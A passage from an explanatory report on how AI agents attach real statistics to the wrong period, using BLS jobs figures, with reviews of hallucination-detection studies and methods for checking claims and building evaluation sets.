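Because the differences are large, a reader who has the correct payroll figure can easily recognise a misdated one. Without the correct figure, general knowledge can mislead the reader. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), the economy added an average of 166,000 jobs a month in 2023 and 2024. Someone who remembers those years would find the agent's 162,000 normal and might doubt the true figure of 29,000.

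Forecasts are no better as a test. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000 in September, so the invented 95,000 looks more plausible than either real number. The BLS 90 percent confidence interval extends about 122,000 either side of its estimate. For an estimate of 29,000, the interval runs from a loss of 93,000 to a gain of 151,000, which includes the invented figure but not the misdated one. A reader who judged by size alone would therefore be more likely to reject the misdated figure, which came from a real report, than the invented one, although neither is what BLS published for September.

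The November 2026 figures were an even bigger surprise. BLS reported a loss of 6,000 jobs. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times, and REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* used a forecast of about 86,000. If one agent had reported the loss and another had repeated October's first estimate of 165,000, a reader might well have asked the first agent to check its work.

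Revisions can make a wrong payroll figure seem reasonable too. In the August 2026 report, the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed July's estimate from a loss of 23,000 to a gain of 21,000. A reader who knows that estimates are revised may assume an unfamiliar number is an earlier or later estimate for the same month. Sometimes it is, but the reader needs both the month and the release date to check.

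### Confident errors about real documents

Misdated statistics are one of several errors a model can make while working from a genuine source. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) studied such errors in a task that resembles a journalist's research. They collected 300 documents about efforts to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers.

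The researchers wrote five questions, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments to a detailed one about particular court cases. They tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. Each tool answered the questions with 10, 100 and all 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted only 100 at a time. ChatGPT therefore produced 10 responses and the other tools produced 15 each.

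One of the researchers then checked every sentence. Twelve of the 40 responses, or 30 percent, contained at least one error. The rate was 40 percent for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 percent for NotebookLM. Responses with errors often had more than one, averaging four for Gemini and three for NotebookLM.

Most of the errors were confident claims that the documents didn't support, rather than invented people, organisations or numbers. For instance, the models described an article as written for a general audience, with no evidence for this in the text. They also presented opinions as facts, restating a senator's view from a hearing as a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok.

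Dropping the senator's name is like dropping the month from a statistic in an agent's notes. In both cases the model omits words that limit the claim, and the shorter sentence sounds more certain.

The study doesn't show how often models misdate figures, though, because it doesn't describe any cases. That may be because its documents are about one legal dispute, which gives a model fewer chances to confuse two monthly estimates than a folder of jobs reports would.

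Its other results are also rough. Errors appeared in 12 of 40 responses, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 18 to 45 percent for the overall error rate, even if the responses are treated as independent. NotebookLM had errors in 2 of 15 responses, compared with 10 of 25 for the other two tools together. If all three were equally reliable, NotebookLM would do at least that well about 7 percent of the time. Hagar and colleagues think NotebookLM's citations helped, but acknowledge that the tools also use different models and handle documents differently.

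Their conclusion that "models don't invent facts" is also too strong. Several of the errors contained made-up quotations. In another case, ChatGPT presented the possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that wasn't in the document it cited.

Hagar and colleagues still recommend checking everything against the source, but they suggest that "facts and entities are likely accurate" and that interpretation and attribution need closer attention. That could make a journalist too confident about economic statistics, because a sentence can give the right number and agency but the wrong month. The period needs to be checked as carefully as the speaker of a quotation.

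### What a link can and can't do

A citation also lets the reader find the error. The second agent's link leads to a report with September in its title and the correct gain of 29,000 in its text. A reader who opens it and looks for September's payroll growth will see within seconds that the answer is wrong.

Whether a reader catches the error depends on what they search for. A reader who searches for "September" finds 29,000, which contradicts the answer. Searching for "162,000" instead turns up the revision of August's figure, which seems to support the answer unless the reader also notices the month. The unemployment rate is even easier to misread. The main table in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' October report lists rates of 4.2, 4.1, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.1 percent for June to October. A reader trying to confirm 4.1 percent for September will see that figure for both August and October, next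 to the correct 4.2.

If the link had gone to the August report, its title alone would have given readers a reason to doubt the figure. A link that looks less suitable for the question can therefore make the mistake easier to spot.

When a tool links to a whole document, readers must do much of the checking themselves. Hagar and colleagues recommend that tools link to the exact passage behind each claim. For the 162,000 figure, the link would lead to a sentence about August, so readers could find the mismatch without searching a long report, though they would still have to open the link and compare the months.

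Hagar and colleagues cite earlier research in which news readers reported less trust in stories that used language models. But someone who distrusts an AI agent can still trust BLS, and the link makes the number look like the agency's own statement. BLS did publish the number, but for August, not for the period the agent assigned it to.

No experiment appears to have tested whether readers catch misdated figures less often than invented ones. Hagar and colleagues judged the responses themselves, and Kim and Huang used a language model to score the agents in their database study, so neither study shows what an ordinary reader would notice. The comparison of checks above suggests that misdated figures are harder to catch, but readers who never open a link might miss both kinds equally often.

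A direct test would give people the same answer with either a correct, an invented or a misdated figure and ask whether they would rely on it. The invented and misdated numbers would need to be equally plausible, because otherwise readers might reject one for its size. The correct answers would show how often readers reject everything. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of readers who catch each kind of error, the number needed in each group is roughly

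*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If 40 percent caught the invented figure and 30 percent caught the misdated one, the test would need about 350 people per group. Recording whether they opened the link, and what they searched for on the page, would show whether they had missed the correct figure or had found the wrong one and stopped looking.

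## Checking a single claim

A useful check is to look up what BLS published for the month in the claim, then compare the agent's number with it. Searching the September jobs report for the agent's 162,000 finds the number but doesn't confirm that it belongs to the month in the claim. A person with a browser or a program with access to the same pages can follow the steps below.

### From the claim to the published figure

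The checker first splits the answer into claims, then splits each claim into its parts. The agent gave two figures, so it made two claims.

| Part | Payroll claim | Unemployment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Monthly change in nonfarm payrolls | Unemployment rate |
| Value | +162,000 | 4.1 percent |
| Period | September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Release | BLS jobs report for September | BLS jobs report for September |
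| Release date | October 2, 2026 | October 2, 2026 |

If the answer leaves out part of the claim, the checker should record that part as missing rather than guess it. A claim without a period can't pass or fail, because the checker doesn't know which figure to look up.

Next, the checker opens the cited source and reads its title. The heading of a jobs report gives the reference month, a release number, and the day and time of publication. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics numbered the August 2026 issue USDL-26-1435 and published it at 8:30 a.m. on September 4. For a figure in a table, the checker also reads the full column heading, including any line above it that gives the length of the period.

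The agent's claims pass this step because the link leads to a report with September 2026 in its title. A claim citing the jobs report for October 2025 would fail, because BLS never issued one.

The checker then compares the release date with the publisher's calendar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES News Release Dates* has a row for each reference month. The row for December 2025 lists January 9, 2026 for the jobs report, January 13 for a report on real earnings and January 2 for one on strikes, so a program has to read the right column. The bureau's *CPS release calendar* is organized by release date, with the reference period beside it. Two of its entries from January 2026 are six days apart, but one is for a report on work experience in 2024 and the other is for a report on weekly earnings in 2025.

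The same calendar includes a warning that dates may change because of a lapse in government services. If the calendar and the report's heading give different dates, the heading is better evidence of when the report came out.

Other dates on a publisher's website can look like release dates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics article *Total nonfarm payroll employment edged up 119,000 in September 2025* (2025) is dated December 2, twelve days after the report it summarises. The suggested citation on a similar Bureau article about August 2026 ends with "visited September 10, 2026", which is a collection date. An agent that gave either date as the release date would be wrong, even if it had the right number and month.

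October 2 is the correct date for the September report, so the agent's claims have passed every step so far. They fail when the checker looks up the values. Because the claims cite a specific release, the correct figures are the ones published in it, even if BLS has revised them since. The October 2 report listed a September payroll gain of 29,000 and an unemployment rate of 4.2 percent. *US job growth slows sharply in September; unemployment rate rises to 4.2%*, in The Business Times, gives the same figures.

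### Looking for a prior-period match

A value that fails the check could be an invention, a typing error or a real figure for another month. To find out which, the checker compares it with the estimates for neighbouring months. BLS had published these payroll estimates by October 2. The latest July estimate comes from BolNews' *US Jobs Growth Slows Sharply*.

| Report | July | August | September |
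|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | −23,000 | | |
| August 2026 | +21,000 | +162,000 | |
| September 2026 | −10,000 | +133,000 | +29,000 |

The agent's 162,000 is the first print for August, so it is a prior-period match. A checker that used only the latest estimates, in the bottom row, would have found no match and might have concluded that the agent invented the number. The comparison therefore has to include earlier vintages.

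It should also include the following month and the same month a year earlier, because an agent can pick up figures from those months too. But a longer list produces more matches by chance. Suppose an invented payroll figure is equally likely to be any whole thousand from −200,000 to +200,000. It would match one of the five estimates for July and August about 1.2 percent of the time (5/401). With 50 different estimates on the list, the chance would be about 12 percent.

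The unemployment rate changes little from month to month, so a match with August is weaker evidence than the payroll match. Together, though, the two matches suggest that the agent took both numbers from August. The checker can then report "a BLS figure for August, not September", which helps an editor more than "unsupported".

### One record for all the parts

The test can be written formally. Let a claim be *c* = (*m*, *v*, *p*, *r*, *d*), for measure, value, period, release and release date, and let *B* be the set of published records, each with the same five parts. The claim passes if *B* contains a single record *b* for which

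*m*_b = *m*_c, *p*_b = *p*_c, *r*_b = *r*_c, *d*_b = *d*_c and |*v*_b − *v*_c| ≤ τ,

where τ is an allowance for rounding. It fails if the checker has the record for that measure, period and release but the value or date differs. It also fails if the publisher confirms that no such figure or release exists. If the checker can't obtain the record, or the claim lacks a part needed to find it, there is no verdict.

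The words "a single record" do most of the work. A weaker test asks of each part whether some record contains it, and allows a different record for each. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", and *k* standing for any of the parts, the two tests are

all parts together: ∃*b* ∀*k*: *b*ₖ = *c*ₖ

each part separately: ∀*k* ∃*b*: *b*ₖ = *c*ₖ.

The difference shows when the agent's payroll claim is set below two genuine records.

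| | Value | Period | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| August record | +162,000 | August 2026 | September 4 |
| September record | +29,000 | September 2026 | October 2 |
| Agent's claim | +162,000 | September 2026 | October 2 |

Every entry in the bottom row also appears somewhere above it, so the claim passes if the checker tests each part separately. The claim fails only when the checker compares the whole row with each record, because neither record matches all of it.

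The weaker test, which checks the parts of a claim separately, accepts more false claims as a report covers more periods. If a report gives different values for *n* months, there are *n*² ways to pair a month with a value, and only *n* of them are true. The September report has payroll figures for three months, so the weaker test would accept nine pairings, six of them false.

### Searching for the number

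The simplest automated check searches the cited page for the number in the claim. False claims about jobs reports can easily pass this check, because BLS prints its old estimates beside the new ones. The September 2025 release, quoted in *September Employment Report* (Calculated Risk, 2025), cut July's gain by 7,000, from 79,000 to 72,000, and August's figure by 26,000, from +22,000 to −4,000. A claim that gave any of these six numbers as the September figure would pass, although the actual gain was 119,000.

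Careless matching adds more errors. A program that ignores signs would accept a gain of 4,000 in August, when BLS had reported a loss of 4,000. One that ignores where a number begins would match "19,000" to the end of "119,000".

Requiring the month to appear on the page doesn't help, because September is in the report's title. Requiring the month and the number to appear in the same sentence is stricter, but it can still accept a false pairing. For example, a sentence in The Business Times gives a gain of 29,000 "last month" after growth of 133,000 in August. The false claim "payrolls rose by 29,000 in August" would pass because the sentence contains both "29,000" and "August". The true claim about September would fail because the sentence doesn't name that month.

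### A score for dates alone

Some software tests dates without testing the numbers attached to them. The documentation for tempoeval's *Temporal Faithfulness*, a measure for systems that answer from retrieved documents, describes two modes. The faster one compares years:

score = |*A* ∩ *D*| / |*A*|,

where *A* is the set of years in the answer and *D* is the set of years in the retrieved documents. The score is the share of the answer's years that also appear in the documents.

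This formula gives a perfect score to the error that Jiang and colleagues found, in which a model swapped a company's percentages for 2022 and 2023. Both years in the answer also appear in the filings, so the score is 2/2, or 1. Each percentage is paired with the wrong year, but the formula has no term for the percentages.

The agent's payroll claim would also score 1, because the only year in the answer is 2026 and the report contains it. This is an inference from the documentation, which defines the comparison in terms of years and uses only years in its examples. The software should therefore treat August and September 2026 as the same, but the documentation doesn't discuss monthly data. Running the software on a jobs report would test this.

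The slower mode uses a language model to extract "temporal claims" and judge each against the documents. Its score is

(supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / total claims.

The documentation describes temporal claims as dates, durations and sequences. It doesn't specify whether the judge must also check a number that goes with a date. If the judge takes "September 2026" alone as the claim, the agent's answer will pass.

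A judge may catch the error and still not flag the answer as a serious hallucination. Suppose it extracts two claims from the answer. The first, that BLS published the report on October 2, is true. The second, that payrolls rose by 162,000 in September, is false. The score is therefore 0.5. According to the documentation, a score below 0.5 indicates serious hallucination, so this answer narrowly misses the threshold.

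The measure catches dates that the documents don't mention, which is its stated purpose. In one documented example, an answer about 2007 and 2010 scores 0 because the documents cover 2008 and 2009. But an agent that puts a real figure in the wrong month usually names a month that the documents do mention, so the measure can miss this error.

### Entailment models and language-model judges

An entailment model classifies whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. A developer can also give a general language model the claim and the source and ask for a verdict. Unlike a text search, either method could check the number together with its month, but its usefulness depends on how reliably it does so.

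Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) tested this most directly in *FRED*, which is unrelated to the St. Louis Fed's database of the same name. Their prompt defines a temporal error as a wrong reference to time or the use of figures from the wrong period. They had language models insert errors into correct answers about company accounts, then measured how well other models found them.

| Model | Temporal errors found | Temporal flags that were right |
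|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.4% | 21.7% |
| o3 | 78.5% | 89.9% |
| Phi-4, trained on 36,000 examples of the task | 91.7% | 95.1% |

On the simpler question of whether a passage has any error, GPT-4.1 mini caught 98.4 percent of the faulty passages, but only 64.3 percent of the passages it flagged were faulty. About two thirds of the researchers' training data contained errors, so if the test data had a similar mix, flagging every passage would have done as well.

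The inserted errors were also easier to catch than the agent's. In one example, a model changed a bond's due date from September 2018 to August 2008. A checker can reject that date if it doesn't appear in the source. The same check would miss the agent's error, because the month is in the report's title and the number is in its text. Phi-4 also had the advantage of training on errors made in the same way as those in the test.

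In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested a language-model detector on answers about SEC filings, including 441 with errors about time. The paper gives conflicting results for the original detector. One breakdown shows that it missed 11.1 percent of these errors, and another shows that it caught them all. An improved version caught 98.7 percent, but its instructions call for comparing the answer with the correct one, which a checker in everyday use doesn't have.

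*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) is closer to the step-by-step check. It splits an answer into small claims, extracts the value, unit, period and entity from each numerical one, and looks for a matching table cell. On claims about time, they report an F1 score of 92.3 out of 100, compared with 74.1 for SelfCheckGPT. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right. SelfCheckGPT compares several answers from the same model and treats disagreement as a warning, so it may miss the error if an agent keeps reading the August report and answers 162,000 every time.

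*FinGround* also tested HHEM, a classifier from the company Vectara that scores whether a source supports a claim. HHEM scored 76.3 across all kinds of claim, but the paper gives no separate result for claims about time. About 19 percent of the errors that *FinGround* missed involved an unstated period, which supports giving no verdict when a claim doesn't state its period.

Many other tests change only the number. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (2025) created wrong figures by altering real ones by 10 to 50 percent. Changing September's 29,000 this way gives a figure such as 20,000 or 40,000, which a simple search of the report could expose. A detector could do well on such examples and still accept 162,000.

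*NumPert* (2025) found that leading models often failed to notice altered numbers when checking claims against evidence. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), extra training on altered claims made models substantially more reliable. Both results concern altered numbers, so they don't show how the same models would handle a correct number assigned to the wrong month.

Checks of a document's internal consistency can miss figures from the wrong period. If an agent copies a whole column from last year's accounts, the numbers still add up. *FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds its test from nine common faults in company filings, including negative values and totals that don't add up, but none of the nine is a figure from the wrong period.

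### Matching whole records in practice

US companies file their accounts in a format called XBRL, which uses machine-readable tags to give each figure's concept, period and unit. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses these tags to check answers much as the formal test requires. A language model first identifies the concept, period and unit the question needs. Code then looks for a tagged figure that matches on all three, so it rejects a figure for the right concept in the wrong year.

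If the answer needs a calculation, VeriFin takes the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, never from the answer it is checking. A solver then compares the result with the agent's number. The output is "verified" (pass), "violated" (fail) or "abstain" (no verdict).

On 600 questions answered by the model Qwen3-30B, a language-model judge accepted 87 wrong answers and 166 correct ones. VeriFin accepted no wrong answers and 304 correct ones. Two published claim checkers, FinDVer and VerifierFC, accepted 34 and 27 wrong answers. The paper doesn't separate wrong periods from other mistakes, so these numbers don't measure how often each method catches a wrong period.

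The benefit was much smaller with a stronger model, GPT-5.5, which gave only three wrong answers to the same 600 questions. The judge accepted one of them. VeriFin rejected all three but also rejected 37 correct answers, so a reviewer would have had to look through 40 rejections to find three errors.

Some false rejections came from the checker's own mistakes about periods. In one case, VeriFin compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with figures for fiscal 2026. The language model chooses the period before the code matches records, so if it chooses the wrong one, the code makes an exact comparison with the wrong record. A checker should show the period it used so that a person can compare it with the question.

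### What the tool trace adds

The published record is enough to show that the agent's claim is false. With the tool trace, a developer can also find where the wrong month came in by comparing the period in the user's question, the period the agent requested, the period of the data it received and the period it wrote.

| Question | Requested | Returned | Written | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
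| September | September | August | September | The tool returned another month, and the model relabelled the figure |
| September | August | August | September | The agent requested the wrong month, then relabelled the figure |
| September | August | August | August | The label is right, but the figure doesn't answer the question |
| September | September | September | August | The model changed the month when writing |
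| September | September | September | September | Nothing, as far as the months go; the value still needs checking |

The entry under "returned" should come from the report's title, the column heading or the period field beside the value, not from any other date in the trace. Oh and colleagues found that publication dates, last-modified dates and even administrative dates described as irrelevant could change models' answers, so code that reads only the period fields is safer for this comparison than a language model that sees the whole trace.

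The code should compare actual start and end dates, because matching labels can hide a mismatch. In the case from Kim and Huang's study, "2023FY" would have appeared in both the request and the response, but the database used that label for the year after the one in the question.

A developer can also search the trace for the number. If the agent opened only the August report, its 162,000 came from that report. If it opened both reports, the number appears in each as the first estimate for August, so the trace can't show which page the model used. If the number is in none of the tool outputs, the model must have calculated it, remembered it or made it up.

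A claim can be consistent with the agent's trace and still be false, because the source may be wrong. If an agent took August's unemployment rate from the misleading headline *U.S. Payrolls Rise 29,000 in September as Unemployment Holds at 4.2%*, the trace would seem to support the answer. Only a comparison with BLS data would reveal the error.

### Hard cases

When two months have the same value, as July and August 2026 do for unemployment, a claim that rests on the wrong month's figure still passes the check. It should pass, because the value is correct, but only the trace can reveal the faulty lookup. The program should look for a prior-period match only after the value has failed for the month named. If it searched for earlier matches first, it would raise a false alarm on every correct claim about August.

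Revisions cause many false alarms. "Payrolls rose by 162,000 in August" was correct on September 4, but a checker that used the current estimate would reject it after October 2. If the claim names a release, the checker should use the figure from that release. Otherwise, it should check all the vintages, report which one matches, and withhold a verdict until someone decides which vintage the claim needs. For July 2026, the choice of vintage determines whether the figure is a gain or a loss, because the August report showed a gain and the reports before and after it showed losses.

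Guo and colleagues traced 31 percent of *FinGround*'s false alarms to restated figures, where the documents contained both the old and the new value. When the system rewrites an answer, it uses the most recent filing and flags the conflict. This suits a question about the current estimate but not one about the figure first published.

A release calendar can help distinguish a revision from a suspicious change. *RAGShield* (2026), a system for detecting manipulated government figures, flags any change that falls outside the agency's expected update dates. It would not flag the October 2 cut in August's payroll gain, but it would flag the same change on October 10. Because the system checks only timing here, it would miss a false number introduced on a release day and wrongly flag a genuine correction made between releases. It does not assess figures without a defined schedule.

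Rounding can cause either a false alarm or a miss, depending on the allowance. Hall and colleagues allow half a unit in the last digit the filing reports. For payrolls in thousands, that is 500 jobs, so "about 30,000" would fail against 29,000. A fairer allowance would depend on how precisely the claim is worded, so "about 30,000" would cover 25,000 to 35,000 and pass. But "about 4 percent" would cover 3.5 to 4.5 percent, which includes the unemployment rate for every month from January to November 2026. When the allowance also covers the values for neighbouring periods, the checker should give no verdict on the period.

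Small differences are hard for language models too. When Guo and colleagues tested *FinGround* on 50 false values within 5 percent of the truth, it caught 71.4 percent of them. An unemployment rate of 4.1 percent is only 2.4 percent below a rate of 4.2, so the most likely wrong-month value falls within that range. Some models have more trouble with false alarms. In *FinVerBench* (2026), 12 of 14 complete test runs caught at least 87 percent of the visible errors in financial statements, but models struggled to tell real errors from normal discrepancies in financial data.

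A checker that records only when a period ends can miss a year-to-date figure presented as a quarterly one. In the invented company accounts in the section on reading figures, revenue was $412 million for the third quarter and $1,205 million for the first nine months, and both periods end on September 30. A checker that looks only at the end date would accept $1,205 million as the quarterly figure, but one that also looks at the start date would reject it. The search for neighbouring values should then include year-to-date totals, because if it covered only other quarters, the $1,205 million would look fabricated.

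Some companies publish a figure for nine months but none for the third quarter. An agent can work out the quarter by subtracting the six-month total from the nine-month total. For example, it might subtract a six-month total of $793 million and get $412 million for the quarter. No published record contains the $412 million, so a strict checker would wrongly flag it. The checker should do the subtraction itself or give no verdict.

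A replaced source page can also make a correct claim look wrong and a false one look right. For example, an agent might correctly report a September gain of 29,000 and link to the web address that always shows the latest jobs report. After November 6, that page shows the October report, which lists September's gain as 60,000. A checker that compares only the number would reject the correct figure. It would also accept the false claim that the BLS report of October 2 showed a September gain of 60,000.

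If the checker reads the title first, it can identify the page as a different issue and withhold a verdict until it finds an archived copy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics names archived reports by release date, so a program can use the calendar to find the right copy. It needs the actual release date, which was November 20 for the delayed September 2025 issue. Many publishers keep no such archive, but a later check is still possible if the agent saves a copy of each page it cites.

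## Testing a whole system for the error

To estimate how often an agent misdates figures, a team needs many questions with known answers, and the estimate depends heavily on which questions the team picks. For example, an agent that always returns the newest figure in its database would score 100 percent on a test that asks only about the latest month.

### Building the questions

The team can expose this habit by asking about the same measure in neighbouring periods. Suppose it asks on October 13, 2026 for payroll growth in August and then, in a separate conversation, for September's. An agent that always gives the newest figure will get September right and August wrong. An agent that relies on an old copy of the August report will probably do the reverse.

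The test should also cover the days just before and after a release, revised figures, missing figures, and fiscal years that differ from calendar years. A small test set might look like this.

| Question | When asked | Correct answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll growth in September 2026 | October 1 | Not yet published | August's 162,000 |
| Payroll growth in September 2026 | October 2, after 8:30 a.m. | +29,000 | August's 162,000 or 133,000 |
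| Payroll growth in August 2026, as first reported | October 13 | +162,000 | The revised 133,000 |
| Payroll growth in August 2026, current estimate | October 13 | +133,000 | The first print, 162,000 |
| Unemployment rate in October 2025 | October 13 | No figure exists | September 2025's 4.4 percent |
| A company's revenue for the fiscal year ended March 2023 | Any day | Total for April 2022 to March 2023 | Total for the year before or after |

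Questions tied to a particular day are hard to repeat because the web has changed by the next test. The team can save each day's pages and database responses and have the agent's tools return those copies. These copies make test runs comparable but hide faults such as a slow database update, so the team should also test some questions on the live system on days when new statistics are released.

Software can write most of the questions from a table of published values. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, using databases in which every row has a start date and an end date, such as a list of presidents and their terms. They generated 7,881 questions from real data on subjects including heads of state, marriage law and carbon taxes. After someone updates the database, the same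 code produces an updated test.

A language model turned database queries into plain English questions. In a sample of 130 questions, 91.5 percent matched the original query. In some of the others, the model had shortened a date such as November 1 to "November". In a test about statistics, a fixed template with a blank for the month would avoid that risk.

Fiscal periods need more care because their dates vary by company. To illustrate how their method could be extended, Kim and colleagues map the first quarter of fiscal 2020 to January through March 2020. This mapping is correct only for companies whose fiscal year matches the calendar year. Smith & Wesson's first fiscal quarter, for example, runs from May to July. The table behind the test should therefore hold the actual start and end dates of each company's fiscal periods.

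### Scoring the date apart from the value

Each answer needs separate scores for its value, period and release. The answers below are invented responses to a question asked on October 13 about September's payroll growth.

| Answer | Value | Period | Release | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +29,000 in September, report of October 2 | Right | Right | Right | Correct |
| +162,000 in September, report of October 2 | Wrong | Right | Right | Earlier period |
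| +29,000 in September, report of September 4 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong release |
| +162,000 in August, report of September 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Out of date, but correctly labelled |
| +95,000 in September, report of October 2 | Wrong | Right | Right | Other |

Adding up the marks would rank a false reply above a true one. The reply that puts 162,000 in September is false but has two marks right, while the reply with all three marks wrong is a true statement about August. The team therefore needs the category as well.

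Code can assign the categories by comparing each wrong value with the published record. If the value matches another estimate for the month in the question, the error is a wrong vintage. Otherwise, the code checks earlier and later periods, and labels the value "other" if nothing matches. Some values fit two categories. For example, in late November 2026, an answer of 4.1 percent for September's unemployment rate matches both August and October, so the code should record both matches.

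Testers should count refusals separately from answers. If an agent misdates six answers on a 200-question test, its error rate is 3 percent of all questions, but if it declined half the questions, it misdated 6 percent of the answers it gave.

Kim and colleagues show how many date errors an ordinary accuracy score can miss. They asked eight language models for current facts, such as who holds an office, and for the month and year each fact became true. On questions built from Wikipedia, the models gave the right answer 56.9 percent of the time on average, but gave both the right answer and the right date only 35.2 percent of the time. So the date was wrong or missing in about 38 percent of the correct answers.

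One question was whether Cheoyongmu, a Korean court dance, is on UNESCO's heritage list as "inscribed" or "proclaimed". Seven of the eight models correctly chose "inscribed", but only three gave the right year, 2009. Average accuracy fell most on questions about marriage law, from 83.5 to 40.7 percent, when the date also had to be correct. Many of those questions have only two possible answers, legal or illegal, so the answer is far easier to guess than the date.

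The pattern changed when the prompt included the relevant database rows. On questions with a single answer, seven of the eight models scored higher on dates than on answers. Qwen2-72B scored 86.4 percent on dates and 63.4 percent on answers, and got both right in 57.0 percent of cases. A team therefore can't assume that dates will be the weak point of an agent with good tools.

Some of the questions had no correct answer. One asked which US president's term ended exactly half a year before January 20, 2001, and a model answered Bill Clinton, who left office on that day. GPT-4o handled 62.4 percent of such questions correctly and Mixtral-8x7B only 7.8 percent. Questions about a month for which BLS hasn't published data yet also test whether a model can recognize that a question has no correct answer.

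These models are old, with GPT-4o among the strongest, and none worked as an agent. The dates also marked when a fact began or ended, which differs from the period a statistic describes. The scoring method carries over to statistics better than the percentages do. Telling a model to state a date makes scoring easier but may also reduce the model's errors, so a team should score some answers in the system's usual format.

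### Testing with documents that replace one another

In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) built a test from 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. When an order changes a duty rate from a certain date, the old rate is still the right answer for the period before it. Nine models answered 3,050 questions under three conditions: from memory, with extracts from a search, and with the complete documents behind each question.

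For most written answers, three language models (including Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the nine in the test) judged the meaning and the dates, and code turned their majority votes into a score. An answer that should contain one date received

0 if the date was wrong,

0.5 if the date was right but the meaning was wrong, and

1 if both were right.

This scoring rule gives no credit to an answer with a wrong date, which suits questions about when a rule took effect. But it would give half credit to "payrolls rose by 162,000 in September", because the month is the expected one and only the value is wrong. In a test for misdated statistics, that answer should score zero. Sobhani and colleagues also report a strict score without the half credit. GPT-5.2 with the complete documents had the best average strict score across their tasks, at 68.5 percent.

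Among answers that needed a date, the share with the right meaning and the wrong date was 2 percent from memory, 6 percent with search and 10 percent with the complete documents. In that last condition, 20 percent of answers had the right date and the wrong meaning. These figures don't support the researchers' claim that wrong dates are the main remaining fault once a model has the documents.

The researchers preceded 116 of the questions with a false statement, such as a claim that an order contained rules it didn't. The judges recorded whether each answer used the false statement, gave the official value, mixed the two or mentioned the conflict.

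| What the model had | Used the planted claim | Gave the official value |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 65% | 14% |
| Search extracts | 15% | 50% |
| Complete documents | 16% | 66% |

Models mentioned the conflict in 7 percent of answers without documents and about 26 percent with them. Even with the complete documents, no model got more than 27.6 percent of these questions fully right. Sobhani and colleagues conclude that models follow a confident false statement over the official text. But the category counts, unlike the accuracy score, show that only 16 percent of answers used the planted claim when the documents were there, so most of the failures must have another cause, such as a wrong or missing date.

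Another of their cases is the duty-free baggage allowance for airline crew, which went from 100 dollars to 300 and then down to 150. Without documents, all nine models put 150 before 300, as if the allowance had only risen. With the documents, eight got the order right. A revenue test should therefore include companies whose sales fell, because an agent could otherwise pass by guessing that later figures are higher.

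### A trial with ordinary search tools

The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), by Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness, describes a trial of chatbots and search tools that the public uses. On June 4 and 5, 2025, Nellis and Furness asked a range of these tools for the percentage change in UK gross domestic product "quarter by quarter for 1973" and compared the replies with the current figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

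| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Copilot, first run | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Copilot, second run | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Google search summary | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 3.7% or 13.2% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | −0.6% |

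ChatGPT's answer is a wrong-vintage error. It cited an older ONS page whose data stop in 2018, and ONS has since revised the figures for the first two quarters by 0.1 percentage points each. The older page and the current one were both still online at nearly identical addresses. Nellis and Furness suspect that Copilot's first answer also came from an outdated page, though its figures differ from those on the page ChatGPT used.

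The mistake in Google's summary may be the measure of growth rather than the period. The four quarterly changes from the ONS compound to 1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 = 1.037, so the economy grew by 3.7 percent over the whole year, which is one of the two values in the summary for the fourth quarter. The summary may show growth since the same quarter a year earlier, which the wording of the question didn't rule out.

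Claude gave no figures. The first source it listed was the correct ONS page, but with the display set to years instead of quarters.

Repeating the question often changed the answer. Copilot went from wrong to right, Perplexity gave new numbers each time, and ChatGPT declined to answer on a later day. Meta's Llama 3.1, which ran without web access, produced four different sets of figures in four attempts.

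In Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Nellis blamed the errors mainly on old web pages with outdated figures. The trial's evidence for this is strongest for ChatGPT, since DeepSeek cited no sources and Llama had no pages to read. Nellis also told Research Live that Google's chatbot and search summary agreed when the pair retested them in September. A trial with one question can show that these mistakes happen and that answers vary, but it can't give an error rate.

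### Swapping collection dates as an audit

Oh and colleagues found that changing only the collection dates beside two documents could change a model's answer. A team can run the same experiment on its own agent, using the agent's usual prompts and tool format.

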